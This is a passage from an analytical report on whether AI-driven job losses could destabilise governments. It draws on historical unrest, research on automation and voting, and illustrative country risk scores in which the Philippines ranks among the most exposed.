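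Joblessness alone can't explain the timing of Tunisia's 2011 revolution. In 2008, people in the mining region of Gafsa protested for months over unfair hiring at the state phosphate company. The police contained the protests, and Ben Ali stayed in power.

Bangladesh's unrest in 2024 is the case most clearly about jobs. That June, a court restored a rule that reserved 30% of government posts for descendants of people who fought in the 1971 war of independence. Around 400,000 graduates compete each year for about 3,000 civil service places, so the rule further reduced other applicants' already small chances.

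The government fell even though the students won on jobs. On July 21 Bangladesh's Supreme Court cut the reserved share of government posts from 56% to 7%. By then security forces had killed well over 100 people, and the protesters wanted justice for the dead. Soon they also demanded the prime minister's resignation. Many Bangladeshis had no faith in elections, since the main opposition party had boycotted the one in January. The prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled two weeks after the ruling, when the army would not use force to keep people off the streets.

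Jobs were mostly a background issue in Nepal's 2025 protests. About a fifth of young people in the labor force were unemployed, and hundreds of thousands of Nepalis leave each year to work abroad. But the protests began when the government blocked 26 social media platforms, which many families use to talk to relatives overseas. Young people had also been sharing posts about the luxurious lives of politicians' children. On September 8, police killed 19 protesters. The government lifted the ban that night, but crowds burned the parliament building the next day and Prime Minister KP Sharma Oli resigned.

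In all three countries, protests grew after security forces killed people, and they continued after the government conceded the original demand. This suggests that a government facing protests over AI job losses might do itself more harm by shooting protesters than by failing to create jobs. It also makes unrest hard to predict from economic data, which don't show how the police will respond to protests.

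### Mass unemployment without breakdown

Spain's job losses after 2008 were far larger than those in most forecasts for AI. Employment fell by about 18% in six years, and the unemployment rate rose from 8% to 27%. More than half of young people in the labor force had no work. In the Philippine scenario, by comparison, job losses come to 1.1% of employment.

In May 2011 young Spaniards occupied city squares across the country, and unions later held general strikes. But few people died, the army did not intervene, and the government changed only through elections. The political damage was to the two main parties, whose combined share of the vote fell from 84% in 2008 to 51% in 2015. Podemos, a party founded less than two years before the 2015 election, won about 21%.

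Several things probably helped keep Spain peaceful. Many of the unemployed received benefits in the early years, pensioners supported their adult children, and people could leave to work elsewhere in the European Union. Voters could also vote out the government without bringing down the state. Germany has all of these advantages and more money, so Spain's experience is a reasonable guide to how a severe AI shock might affect it. Spain is a much weaker guide for Kenya or Pakistan, which have few of these advantages.

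South Africa has had official unemployment above 20% for more than two decades. In mid-2021 the rate was 34%, and about 64% among people under 25. That July, riots and looting killed more than 350 people in the provinces of KwaZulu-Natal and Gauteng. Joblessness alone may not explain the timing of the riots, since it had been high for so long.

But unemployment doesn't explain where or when the riots began. They started after former president Jacob Zuma went to prison for contempt of court, and some of his supporters encouraged them. The worst of the violence was in Zuma's home province, KwaZulu-Natal, where unemployment was slightly below the national average, while the Eastern Cape, which had the highest rate in the country at 47%, remained largely calm. Poverty probably helps explain why so many people joined the looting once it began. The government had also ended its emergency grant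 for people with almost no income about ten weeks before the riots, and it brought the grant back soon after them.

The government restored order with the army's help and stayed in power. As in Spain, the larger change came later, in an election. In 2024 the African National Congress lost the majority it had held since the end of apartheid, and a new party led by Zuma won nearly 15% of the vote.

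The table lists the five cases from lowest to highest youth unemployment. The figures are approximate.

| Case | Youth unemployment | Immediate trigger | What the army did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, 2024 | 10–15% | Job quotas | Refused to crush the protests | Breakdown |
| Nepal, 2025 | 21% | Social media ban | Restored order after the prime minister resigned | Breakdown |
| Tunisia, 2010–11 | 30% | A vendor's self-immolation | Didn't save the president | Breakdown |
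| Spain, 2008–15 | Up to 57% | Cuts and joblessness | Had no role | Turn to new parties |
| South Africa, 2021 | 64% | Imprisonment of a former president | Restored order for the government | Riots, later electoral losses |

The three governments that fell had the lowest youth unemployment, but this doesn't mean that unemployment protects governments. Bangladesh's official rate leaves out the many young people with bad jobs. Spain and South Africa also had elections that the opposition could win. The army's behavior and voters' chance of removing the government distinguish these cases much better than unemployment does.

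South Africa may also be a misleading guide to the effects of job losses from AI. People who grew up with mass unemployment may never have expected an office job, whereas sudden automation would affect people who already had one or had spent years studying for one. If disappointment matters more than hardship, a small but sudden loss of jobs could be more dangerous than long-standing mass unemployment.

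### The error of studying only countries that erupted

Five cases are weak evidence, especially since all of them are well known for what happened. Journalists and researchers tend to notice countries where something dramatic occurred and then look for what those countries have in common. GlobalMarkets' *Street fury a portent of global unrest if economies cannot generate jobs* does this with the 2025 protests, suggesting that if they had one root cause, it was a shortage of stable, well-paid work. But its own examples include protests over politicians' perks in Indonesia and over power and water shortages in Madagascar.

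The same article quotes a World Bank estimate that 1.2 billion young people in developing countries will start looking for work over the next decade, while those countries will create only 400 million jobs. If that is right, nearly every developing country is short of jobs, including the many that had no uprising, so the shortage can't by itself explain why Madagascar's government fell and most others didn't.

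A simple example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose six governments out of 100 fall in a certain period, and five of the six countries had many unemployed graduates. That looks like strong evidence that unemployed graduates bring down governments. Whether it is depends on the other 94 countries:

| | Many unemployed graduates | Few unemployed graduates |
|---|---|---|
| If 40 countries have many | 5 of 40 governments fall (12.5%) | 1 of 60 falls (1.7%) |
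| If 80 countries have many | 5 of 80 governments fall (6.3%) | 1 of 20 falls (5%) |

In the first row, the risk of the government falling is more than seven times as high in countries with many unemployed graduates as in the others. In the second row, the risk is almost the same in both groups. Someone who studied only the six countries whose governments fell couldn't tell the two situations apart. Even in the first row, 35 of the 40 governments with many unemployed graduates survived.

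Spain's calm is only one case, so it doesn't show that job losses are harmless. The studies of commodity prices include places with and without conflict, which is a good reason to give them more weight than accounts of individual uprisings, even though coffee price shocks are very different from job losses in call centers.

Outsourcing may eventually allow a fairer test of how AI affects political stability. If American companies replace their call-center agents with AI within a few years, the Philippines, Jamaica and South Africa would all lose work for the same reason at about the same time. Researchers could then compare how all three governments fared, including any that stayed in power without much trouble.

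## How people have reacted to labor-saving technology

When machines have replaced workers, people have sometimes rioted, but in today's rich democracies they have mostly changed how they vote. Falling coffee prices and budget cuts are only indirect guides to the effects of job losses from AI, because machines didn't replace workers in those cases.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

In the early 1800s, English farm laborers spent much of the winter threshing, or beating grain with a hand tool to separate it from the husk. This earned them up to half of their winter income. A horse-driven threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-driven one about ten times. In August 1830, laborers in Kent began to smash the machines. Over the next two years, there were more than 3,000 riots, arson attacks and similar incidents across 45 counties. They became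 known as the Captain Swing riots, after the invented leader whose name was signed on threatening letters sent to farmers. The army eventually restored order, and a special court passed 252 death sentences.

A poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also contributed, so the machines might have been only a convenient target. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested this with data on 9,674 parishes. They located machines by searching 60 regional newspapers for advertisements, such as those for farms being sold with a thresher, and added machines that appeared in farm surveys. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of the others.

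That comparison could mislead, since farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil. Early machines paid off only for wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Clay parishes had about as much unrest as others before 1830, so the soil itself probably didn't make people riot. Compared with a parish that had no heavy soil, one with nothing else had:

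- 0.033 fewer recorded machines
- 0.214 fewer riots

If soil affected riots only through the machines, each recorded machine caused 0.214 / 0.033, or about 6.5, riots.

This figure is too high because the records omit most machines. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had advertisements that mentioned one. If the records include about one machine in nine, each machine caused roughly 0.7 riots, still more than twice the average of 0.3 per parish. The estimate could also be too high if the poor harvest hurt wheat-growing parishes more than others.

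Laborers who could find other work rioted less. The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town as in the other half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons, the shared land on which laborers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. These are simple correlations, but they fit the idea that displacement is most dangerous when people have neither another job nor another source of income.

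The riots also seem to have slowed the spread of the machines. An earlier version of the study, *Rage Against the Machines*, found that areas with riots adopted new technology and filed patents more slowly for decades. Protests in Manila would be less likely to slow the adoption of AI, because foreign clients decide whether to use it.

### Robots and the radical right in Europe

A factory worker who loses his job to a robot today can vote, unlike nearly all of the Swing rioters. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) examines how such workers voted in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015.

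Measuring exposure by a person's current job would miss those who had already lost out. A welder who now delivers parcels because of a robot would seem to be safe from robots. Anelli and colleagues instead estimated which jobs each person would probably have had in the labor market that existed before the robots came. Their measure is roughly:

exposure = R · Σ(p·a)

Here p is the person's chance of having worked in an occupation, a is how easily machines could automate it, and R is the pace at which the country was adopting robots. Suppose factory jobs score 0.8 for automatability and all other jobs score 0.2. Someone with a 50% chance of factory work has a sum of 0.5, and someone with a 10% chance has 0.26, so the first person is nearly twice as exposed.

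Three researchers at Bocconi University found that people at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th. That is a large difference, given that average support for these parties in the sample was only about 5%. In northern France in 2002, where exposure was especially unequal, the gap reached 6.5 points.

The result held after Anelli and colleagues controlled for hostility to immigration and fear of losing status. But the measure depends partly on people's education and other personal characteristics, which also affect votes in many other ways. To separate these effects, an earlier version, *We Were The Robots* (2019), used the pace of robot adoption in other countries to predict each country's own. It also found that exposed people were less satisfied with democracy and felt they had less political influence.

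Colantone saw one reason for optimism: firms that use robots tend to be successful, so governments can tax them to help the people who lose out, at least when the firms are in the same country.

### Chinese imports and American polarization

Imports can also make a local industry's workers redundant within a few years. China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010, and many American factories closed. In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) compared places with more and less exposure to this competition. They measured exposure by weighting the rise in Chinese imports in each industry by the industry's share of local jobs. If a fifth of a town's workers made furniture and Chinese producers took another 10% of the American furniture market, the town's exposure rose by 2 percentage points. They used only the part of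 import growth that came from changes in China, so that shifts in American demand wouldn't distort the results.

Between 2004 and 2012, Fox News, a conservative channel, increased its share of the cable news audience by 5.2 percentage points more in heavily exposed places (the 75th percentile) than in less exposed ones (the 25th). Political donations shifted toward both extremes. For each extra point of exposure, donations grew by an additional 71% from left-wing donors, 46% from right-wing donors and 24% from moderates, measured against the average of the first and last years, but only the left-wing increase is clearly distinguishable from zero.

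Exposed districts became more likely to elect a Republican to Congress, usually a very conservative one. Exposed counties with a white majority turned toward conservative Republicans, those with a nonwhite majority turned toward liberal Democrats, and moderate Democrats lost in both. Autor and colleagues call their evidence "strong though not definitive".

The Republican share of the vote barely changed, and in some years it fell. The party gained seats because it did better in close races, while Democrats gained votes in places where the result wasn't in doubt. Job losses from AI could have a different political effect because many American office workers live in large cities that Democrats win easily. Their anger might change which Democrat wins the primary but not which party wins the seat.

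### Why people vote instead of rioting

Voting is safer than smashing a machine and requires much less coordination. Joachim Voth, who co-wrote the Swing study, says unrest requires large job losses at the same time and in the same place, among people who share strong interests. In *What history can teach us about AI backlash* (Wyler, 2026), he asks what an office worker at an insurance company has in common with a skilled programmer who can retrain. Voth doubts that AI currently meets these conditions.

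This is a good reason to expect few riots among Swiss or American office workers, but elections may still be turbulent, because people who never meet can vote for the same outsider. In Spain, for example, mass unemployment after 2008 did more damage to the two main parties than to public order.

Outsourced services come closer to the conditions of 1830, because agents in Manila do similar work near one another and could lose it at the same time. But they can vote, and some can find work abroad, so they have more alternatives than the laborers of Kent did.

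### Why the machine often escapes the blame

When workers can't tell why they lost their jobs, politicians offer explanations, and trade and immigration are easier to campaign on than technology. A party can promise tariffs or fewer visas, but few voters want to ban useful software. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Borwein and colleagues, who found that candidates gain less from promising to protect workers against automation and AI than from promising to protect them against offshoring.

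Economic worries can also turn people against immigrants who had nothing to do with the problem. In *How Economic Worries Affect Attitudes Towards Migration*, von Deylen, Wengström and Wichardt (2026) asked some Germans to think about their economic concerns and others to think about something else. The first group became more skeptical about migration. Autor and colleagues suggest that hard times make people identify more strongly with their ethnic or national group, and that politicians take advantage of this.

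Stanig suspects that weaker labor unions help explain why the reaction to robots benefited the right, according to PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*. Unions used to direct workers' anger toward employers. His team was still collecting the data to test this.

### What people think about AI so far

Surveys disagree about whether fear of AI already affects votes. *What is Work For?*, the most recent, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in mid-2026. People who thought AI was likely to take their own job were not significantly more likely to favor a right-wing or populist party, and they viewed AI's political effects slightly more positively than others did. Many of them apparently didn't expect a disaster, since about half of those who valued their work for more than the pay expected AI to increase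 the amount of work in their industry.

People who expected AI to damage their whole industry were much more negative. In Britain, they were also more likely to say that the political and economic system is "rigged". Decline across an industry may therefore matter more for politics than personal risk, although generally pessimistic people might give both answers. The author works for Google DeepMind, an AI company that also supported the survey. The Indian sample is mostly educated and urban, so it represents Bengaluru's software engineers better than India as a whole.

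Other studies do find a link with populism. In the OECD's 2022 Risks That Matter survey, highly educated people who felt threatened by technology were more likely to support right-wing populist parties and less likely to support the left. Golin and Rauh's *The Impact of Fear of Automation* found that American workers who feared losing their jobs to robots or AI held more populist attitudes. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes toward democracy* describes a study of 38 European countries in which people who saw AI as a job killer had more negative attitudes toward democracy. In all of these surveys, distrust of politicians could be a cause of the fear rather than a result.

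In an experiment in late 2024, Battiston and colleagues showed some of their 11,418 participants in the United States, Germany and Italy a statement about AI and automation from an invented politician. Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene, and reading a pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points. Overall, though, the statements made people less willing to sign a petition and less likely to choose the most one-sided petitions. Optimists responded more to bad news and pessimists to good news, so opinions moved closer together.

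Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why few parties campaign on AI, since parties look for issues that divide voters. About 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did.

Two other experiments found changes in what people want from government. Golin and Rauh told workers how likely their occupation was to disappear, which changed how much tax and government support they favored. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, had British adults use generative AI, which increased their support for progressive social policy without making them feel more at risk.

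Better benefits may not be enough to prevent a backlash against automation. *What is Work For?* cites earlier research in which welfare spending did little to reduce the populist reaction. In its own survey, a fifth of workers said they would not quit even for a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that many people who lost their jobs would miss more than the pay.

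### Attacks on AI executives and data centers

In April 2026, a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and then went to the company's headquarters. The same month, someone fired 13 shots into the home of an Indianapolis council member who had backed a data center, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". In June, US authorities said they had foiled a plot to attack a martial arts event at the White House. The National, a newspaper in Abu Dhabi, reported that opposition to data centers was one of the motives.

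Lost jobs don't seem to have been the main motive in any of these cases. The suspect in the attack on Altman's home had written that AI could lead to human extinction, and the shooting in Indianapolis followed a dispute over local development. Attacks by individuals also don't amount to social unrest.

Peaceful opposition is much larger. Data Center Watch, which tracks local campaigns, counted $98 billion of American data center projects that opponents blocked or delayed between March and June 2025. New York State has since announced a temporary halt to new data centers. In Switzerland, activists planned a week-long protest camp under the slogan "Short-Circuit AI". Wyler also cites a report that nearly 30% of knowledge workers in the United States, Britain and Europe sabotage their employer's AI plans, though much of this may be just refusing to use a chatbot rather than anything like machine-breaking.

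### Does AI create the conditions for political violence?

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies terrorism at the Royal Military College of Canada, argued in April 2026 that AI creates conditions in which political violence has often begun, even if violent groups never use it. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI costs some people their jobs, gives governments new powers of surveillance and war, and harms people's personal lives.
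2. Often no identifiable person made the harmful decision. He calls this the "accountability gap".
3. The harm arrives faster than laws, courts and welfare systems can respond, so peaceful ways to seek redress seem closed.
4. A few people turn to violence against whatever they can reach, such as an executive, a local politician or a data center.

Veilleux-Lepage argues mostly by analogy to the Luddites, who broke textile machines in the 1810s, Ted Kaczynski, who mailed bombs to scientists and executives, and animal rights extremists who attacked researchers. All of these cases ended in violence, so they have the same weakness as studies that look only at countries that had uprisings. Veilleux-Lepage doesn't claim to predict how often violence will follow, and he accepts that hundreds of millions of people have grievances like these while only a handful have allegedly acted on them.

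The accountability gap theory is also hard to test. People usually need someone to blame before they turn to violence, so harm that they can't blame on anyone should lead to less violence. Veilleux-Lepage replies that they pick a substitute target. If so, the theory would be consistent with both calm and violence.

The claim about speed has better evidence. Companies have adopted AI far faster than legislatures have passed laws about it, and most of the comparison countries offer little help to office workers who lose their jobs. But the argument relies on cases from North America and western Europe, so it is weak evidence about Kenya or Pakistan. Veilleux-Lepage himself warns against treating opposition to data centers as extremism, partly because people who feel shut out of politics are more likely to become violent.

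### Who loses this time

Robots mostly replaced men in factories, whereas AI threatens office workers, many of them women or graduates. Women and graduates are less drawn to the parties that gained support as robots replaced workers. In *What is Work For?*, the odds of favoring a right-wing or populist party were about 20% lower for women than for men and 39% lower for graduates than for others, after accounting for age, income and other differences. AI job losses in Germany or the United States might therefore help left-wing outsiders, or parties that don't exist yet, more than the radical right. But people can change parties when they lose a career, as highly educated people's answers in the OECD survey suggest.

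Telephone operators are a closer historical match than farm laborers. Between the world wars, American phone companies replaced many operators, most of them young women in cities, with automatic switches. No wave of riots followed. The companies converted their exchanges city by city over decades, while the number of other office jobs was growing. When a call-center agent loses her job to AI, it may have taken over those other office jobs too.

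Education could make displaced workers more effective in politics, as it may have done in the Arab uprisings, and graduates also tend to vote more. But lawyers, illustrators and programmers who worked from home have no shared workplace where they can gather after losing work, and they may see one another as competitors for the remaining jobs. In rich democracies, such people threaten a government more by voting than by rioting. In Manila, where displaced call-center agents could gather in large numbers outside their old offices, the government might face both riots and opposition at the polls.

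## Which countries come out as most exposed

Of the ten comparison countries, the Philippines appears to be the most exposed to political instability from AI job losses. It could lose many office jobs quickly, it depends on foreign clients, few of its unemployed people receive benefits, and its politics are already turbulent. Tajikistan scores slightly higher in some of the calculations below, but only because of a guess about remittances. Germany scores lowest, although it would be near the top if instability meant only electoral upsets.

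These scores are illustrations rather than forecasts, and a score of 0.6 does not mean a 60% probability. The exercise is mainly useful for showing which conclusions hold when the assumptions change.

### Measuring political fragility

Earlier sections gave figures for exposure, foreign earnings and benefits, but not for how easily a shock could unsettle the government. A common measure of this is the Political Stability indicator, which the World Bank's *Political Stability (PV)* (2025) defines as perceptions of how secure political power is and how likely people are to challenge it by violent, coercive or unconstitutional means. The indicator combines expert ratings and surveys on matters such as protests and riots, armed conflict, terrorism, ethnic tensions and whether power changes hands in an orderly way.

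The indicator covers social unrest and breakdown but largely misses electoral upsets, so a country's score might barely change if an anti-establishment party won a peaceful election. It also includes ratings of state repression, so a government that suppresses unrest by force can still get a poor score.

In *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025) explain that the World Bank gives more weight to sources with smaller estimated errors. Even so, only 55% of country pairs have statistically distinguishable 2024 scores. The scores hardly change when the researchers leave out any one source or weight all sources equally. The indicator is therefore a consistent summary of what experts and survey respondents think, but this consistency is not evidence that it predicts anything.

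The indicator's traditional scale runs from about −2.5 (least stable) to 2.5. The *Political Stability World Map 2025* from HistorySaid, a website that republishes the scores, lists India at −0.50, China at −0.64, Tajikistan at −0.65 and Kenya at −0.85. Other pages on the site list the Philippines at −0.44, Pakistan at −1.67 and the United States at −0.03. Recent scores are around 0.3 for Jamaica and around −0.7 for South Africa.

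These copies support a rough ranking at most. For Germany, HistorySaid's *OECD* page gives 0.65, while *Political stability*, on TheGlobalEconomy, gives 0.12. The two sites probably use different versions of the data. Germany comes last in the main calculations with either number.

### Four numbers for each country

Each part of the score runs from 0 (least dangerous) to 1 (most dangerous):

- **Job shock (J)** is the exposure score from Murugan and colleagues, where Burundi's 0.14 becomes 0 and Luxembourg's 0.37 becomes 1.
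- **Foreign earnings (F)** are outsourcing exports plus a quarter of remittances, as a share of GDP. Tajikistan's 12% becomes 1.
- **Weak safety net (N)** is the share of unemployed people who receive no cash benefits.
- **Fragility (P)** is the stability score turned upside down, so that 1.5 becomes 0 and −2.5 becomes 1. Nearly all countries fall in this range.

For the Philippines, the calculation is:

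J = (0.252 − 0.14) / (0.37 − 0.14) = 0.49

F = (8 + 9/4) / 12 = 0.85

N = 1 − 0.056 = 0.94

P = (1.5 + 0.44) / 4 = 0.49

Remittances count for only a quarter because most migrants do work that AI can't easily take over. The exact fraction is a guess. For the American safety net, the calculation uses the pre-pandemic figure for North America.

China and South Africa have no published exposure score, so theirs are rough estimates too. In the data from Murugan and colleagues, an extra 10 percentage points of white-collar employment goes with about 0.024 more exposure. If a third of South African workers and a quarter of Chinese workers have white-collar jobs, extrapolating from the United States' score gives 0.26 for South Africa and 0.24 for China. The same method gives India 0.209, close to its actual score of 0.217.

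| Country | Job shock (J) | Foreign earnings (F) | Weak safety net (N) | Fragility (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| India | 0.33 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Pakistan | 0.37 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Kenya | 0.26 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| South Africa | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Jamaica | 0.55 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Tajikistan | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
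| China | 0.43 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| United States | 0.80 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Germany | 0.84 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |

The three zeros for foreign earnings are approximations. China, the United States and Germany all sell services abroad, but none depends on doing routine office work for foreign clients.

### Adding and multiplying

There are three reasonable ways to combine the parts:

added score = (J + F + N + P) / 4

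multiplied score = J · F · N · P

mixed score = (J + F) / 2 · N · P

The numbers can be compared only within a column. The last column gives each country's highest and lowest rank across nine versions of the added score: the original, four that each double the weight of one part, and four that each leave one part out.

| Country | Added | Multiplied | Mixed | Range of places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
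| Tajikistan | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 1–7 |
| Philippines | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 1–3 |
| Jamaica | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 3–5 |
| Pakistan | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 1–5 |
| India | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 3–8 |
| Kenya | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 5–9 |
| South Africa | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 2–7 |
| United States | 0.47 | 0 | 0.11 | 4–9 |
| China | 0.44 | 0 | 0.09 | 8–10 |
| Germany | 0.26 | 0 | 0 | 8–10 |

Adding the parts gives Germany a score of 0.26, because its safety net only partly offsets its high exposure, while multiplying them gives zero, because the safety net cancels everything else. Zero is surely too low, since a displaced German clerk who receives every benefit she is owed can still vote for a party that wants to upend the political system.

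Multiplying gives an even stranger result for the United States. Its added score is close to South Africa's, but its multiplied score is zero because the country doesn't depend on selling office work abroad. American accountants can still lose their jobs to AI. A country can lose income through domestic job losses or through lost foreign earnings, and either could be enough to cause trouble.

The mixed score avoids this problem by adding those two parts. It then multiplies the sum by the other two, which affect what happens after people lose income. I find it the easiest of the three to defend. It moves Jamaica from third place to fifth, because stable politics now reduce the effect of every other weakness, and it moves Pakistan from fourth to third for the opposite reason.

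### How much the order depends on the assumptions

The Philippines ranks in the top three in all nine versions of the added score, and no other country ranks at the top as consistently. Germany and China never rank above eighth. The order of the countries in between is much less reliable.

Foreign earnings separate the countries more than any other part of the score. Without them, Pakistan comes first with 0.72, while South Africa, the Philippines, the United States, Jamaica, Kenya, Tajikistan and India all score between 0.61 and 0.64. Those seven are effectively tied for anyone who thinks foreign earnings matter little. Leaving out the safety net lifts Germany to eighth, ahead of Kenya and China.

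Tajikistan ranks first, but it falls to eighth if remittances are excluded, and the Philippines then leads by a wide margin. If remittances count in full, Tajikistan stays first and the Philippines falls to fourth, behind Pakistan and Jamaica. At full weight, Tajikistan's remittances are so large that other countries' foreign earnings look small on the same scale.

Using the Fragile States Index to measure fragility changes the order near the top. The index runs from 0 (least fragile) to 120 (most fragile). The Fund for Peace's *FSI 2023 Report* (2023) gives the Philippines 77.8, Tajikistan 74.2, India 74.1 and South Africa 72.0. The World Bank's scores put these four countries in nearly the reverse order, with the Philippines the most stable. When the added score uses the Fragile States Index, the Philippines comes out ahead of Tajikistan by less than 0.01, so the two are effectively level.

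None of the three formulas accounts for how quickly jobs would be lost. Firms in the poorer countries make less use of AI agents and automated workflows than firms in the United States (10%, against 24%). If the poorer countries' job-shock scores are reduced in line with that lower use, the United States rises from eighth place to sixth.

The ten countries were also chosen for their variety, so the one ranked first may not be the most exposed in the world. Nepal, for example, has an exposure score of 0.233, receives remittances worth more than a quarter of its GDP and pays no unemployment benefits. It would probably score about as high as Jamaica, and young protesters have already brought down its government once.

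### Published rankings and whether anyone has tested them

No published ranking seems to combine AI job losses with political risk. Each has its own rankings, and researchers have tested some of these against real outcomes, but not against political instability caused by AI job losses.

| Ranking | What it covers | Test against outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Murugan and colleagues | AI exposure | Predicts AI use, but not tested on job losses or unrest |
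| Garg and colleagues | Exposure to all automation | Predicts firms' use of technology, but not tested on unrest |
| Redl and Hlatshwayo | Risk of social unrest | Correct for about two-thirds of cases a year ahead |
| World Bank | Perceived political stability | Tested for consistency, not for prediction |

Redl and Hlatshwayo come closest, although their data predate generative AI.

Three general rankings of fragility all put the Philippines somewhere in the middle, with real problems but no sign of imminent collapse. Vision of Humanity's *GPI 2024 A3 map poster*, which presents the Global Peace Index, ranks it 104th, more peaceful than India at 116th and Kenya at 122nd. BusinessWorld's *Philippines further improves in 2024 Fragile States Index* reports a score of 75.1, the country's best placing in 18 years. The consulting and insurance company WTW rated its political risk "significant"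 in early 2025, with 58 points out of 100, according to BusinessWorld's *Philippines still at ‘significant’ level in Political Risk Index*.

Such rankings are poor guides to timing. The Eastleigh Voice's *Kenya improves in state fragility ranking in 2024* reports that Kenya had improved to 36th most fragile of 179 countries in the 2024 edition. Protesters stormed Kenya's parliament that same year. Commercial indices can also be too broad to help. Maplecroft, a risk consultancy, found elevated risk of civil unrest in 108 countries, more than half of the world's countries.

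The combined scores here are untested, and can be tested only if AI displaces many workers in several of these countries at about the same time. Until then, the reasons for each country's ranking deserve more attention than its exact score.

### The Philippines and Jamaica

In the Philippines, rapid job losses would most likely lead to an electoral upset in 2028, with protests in Manila beforehand. BTI (2026), a German foundation's assessment of the country, describes significant political and economic upheaval and a falling-out between President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. and Vice President Sara Duterte. Opposition politicians would have good reason to take up the cause of laid-off call-center agents. Protesters could also build on the demonstrations of September 2025, when tens of thousands of people marched in Manila over corruption in flood-control projects.

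Breakdown is less likely but has precedents. Mass protests brought down Marcos's father in 1986 and President Joseph Estrada in 2001, both times after military leaders changed sides. A few hundred thousand unemployed office workers probably couldn't bring down a president alone, but they could enlarge a protest movement that already had support from politicians, the church and part of the army.

The Philippines may not belong at the top, though, because its outsourcing industry is still growing. Ranking it that high assumes that foreign clients could cut their contracts quickly and at the same time, which is possible but hasn't happened so far. If clients instead take a decade to replace their old software, the industry could shrink mostly by hiring fewer people, while remittances continue to support many families.

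Jamaica has a similar economic weakness but much calmer politics. The same two parties have alternated in power since independence in 1962, and angry voters have no strong outsider party to join. Jamaicans who lose call-center jobs might vote for the opposition or stop voting. Only about 40% of registered voters voted in the 2025 election. An ordinary change of government wouldn't count as political instability, so Jamaica's third place in the added score probably exaggerates its risk.

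That judgment could be wrong if the job losses contributed to a different kind of instability. Jamaica has one of the highest murder rates in the world, and gangs control some poor neighborhoods. If many young people in Kingston or Montego Bay suddenly lost formal jobs, crime might rise without any protest or electoral upset, and the three kinds of instability used here would not cover that.

### India by region and graduating class

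India's national score of 0.60 averages places and people with very different risks. If 1.5 million of its 5.95 million technology workers were in Bengaluru, a city with perhaps 6 million workers, the industry would provide a quarter of the city's jobs and 1% of the country's. If the industry then cut a fifth of its staff in every city, Bengaluru would directly lose 5% of its jobs and India about 0.2%.

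The risk also differs by age. India's colleges produce well over a million engineering graduates a year, while the technology industry expected to add 135,000 jobs in its last fiscal year. Companies also hire to replace people who leave, so graduates have more openings than that, but a hiring freeze would hit one graduating class after another. People who graduated in 2024 may have good jobs when more recent graduates with the same degrees can't find one.

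The most likely form of instability in India is unrest among students and jobseekers in individual states. In January 2022, young people in Bihar and Uttar Pradesh blocked railway lines and set train coaches on fire over recruitment for railway jobs. More than 12 million people had applied for about 35,000 posts. Neither the national government nor the state governments fell.

However, these protests were in poor northern states, while most outsourcing jobs are in southern and western cities, where graduates have better prospects and more to lose from an arrest. AI could still contribute to unrest in the north indirectly, because graduates who can't get software jobs may apply for government posts instead, making it even harder for someone from Bihar to get one.

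### Countries that live on remittances

Tajikistan's high score mostly reflects how much damage a loss of remittances would do, not how likely AI is to cause one. Voters there can't remove the government. Small protests are possible, and the state would probably crush them, as it did in the eastern region of Gorno-Badakhshan in 2022, when security forces killed dozens of people.

The more serious danger is breakdown during a change of leadership. Emomali Rahmon has led Tajikistan since 1992, and many observers expect his son to succeed him. Rival members of the elite might accept the son while money is coming in, but be less willing to if migrants were returning without work and the state was short of cash. The country also had a civil war in the 1990s, so people know that a split in the elite can lead to war.

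The best argument for ranking Tajikistan much lower is that remittances fell by at least a third in 2015 without causing mass protests. An AI shock that reached builders and drivers only indirectly would probably be smaller. Russian migration policy is a more immediate threat, since Moscow can expel Tajik workers whenever it wants.

Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador also depend on remittances, but most of their migrants work in the United States, and voters in Honduras and Guatemala can still replace a government. In those two countries, a change of government through elections is more likely than a political breakdown. People who lose income can also try to emigrate, which relieves pressure at home but could create a political dispute with Washington.

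### Fragile countries with fewer office jobs to lose

Pakistan and Kenya could have serious unrest with or without AI. Their exposure scores are low and they sell little office work abroad, so an AI shock would probably be one of many causes. But the shock could arrive when their governments have little money to respond.

Losing online and call-center jobs to AI would give educated young Kenyans another grievance, and the most likely result is another round of street protests. After the 2024 tax protests, President William Ruto brought opposition figures into the government, while the authorities cracked down on protesters and critics, according to BTI. Parliament also removed the deputy president. Bringing opponents into the government may have made Ruto safer for now, but it leaves angry voters with fewer established politicians to support in the 2027 election.

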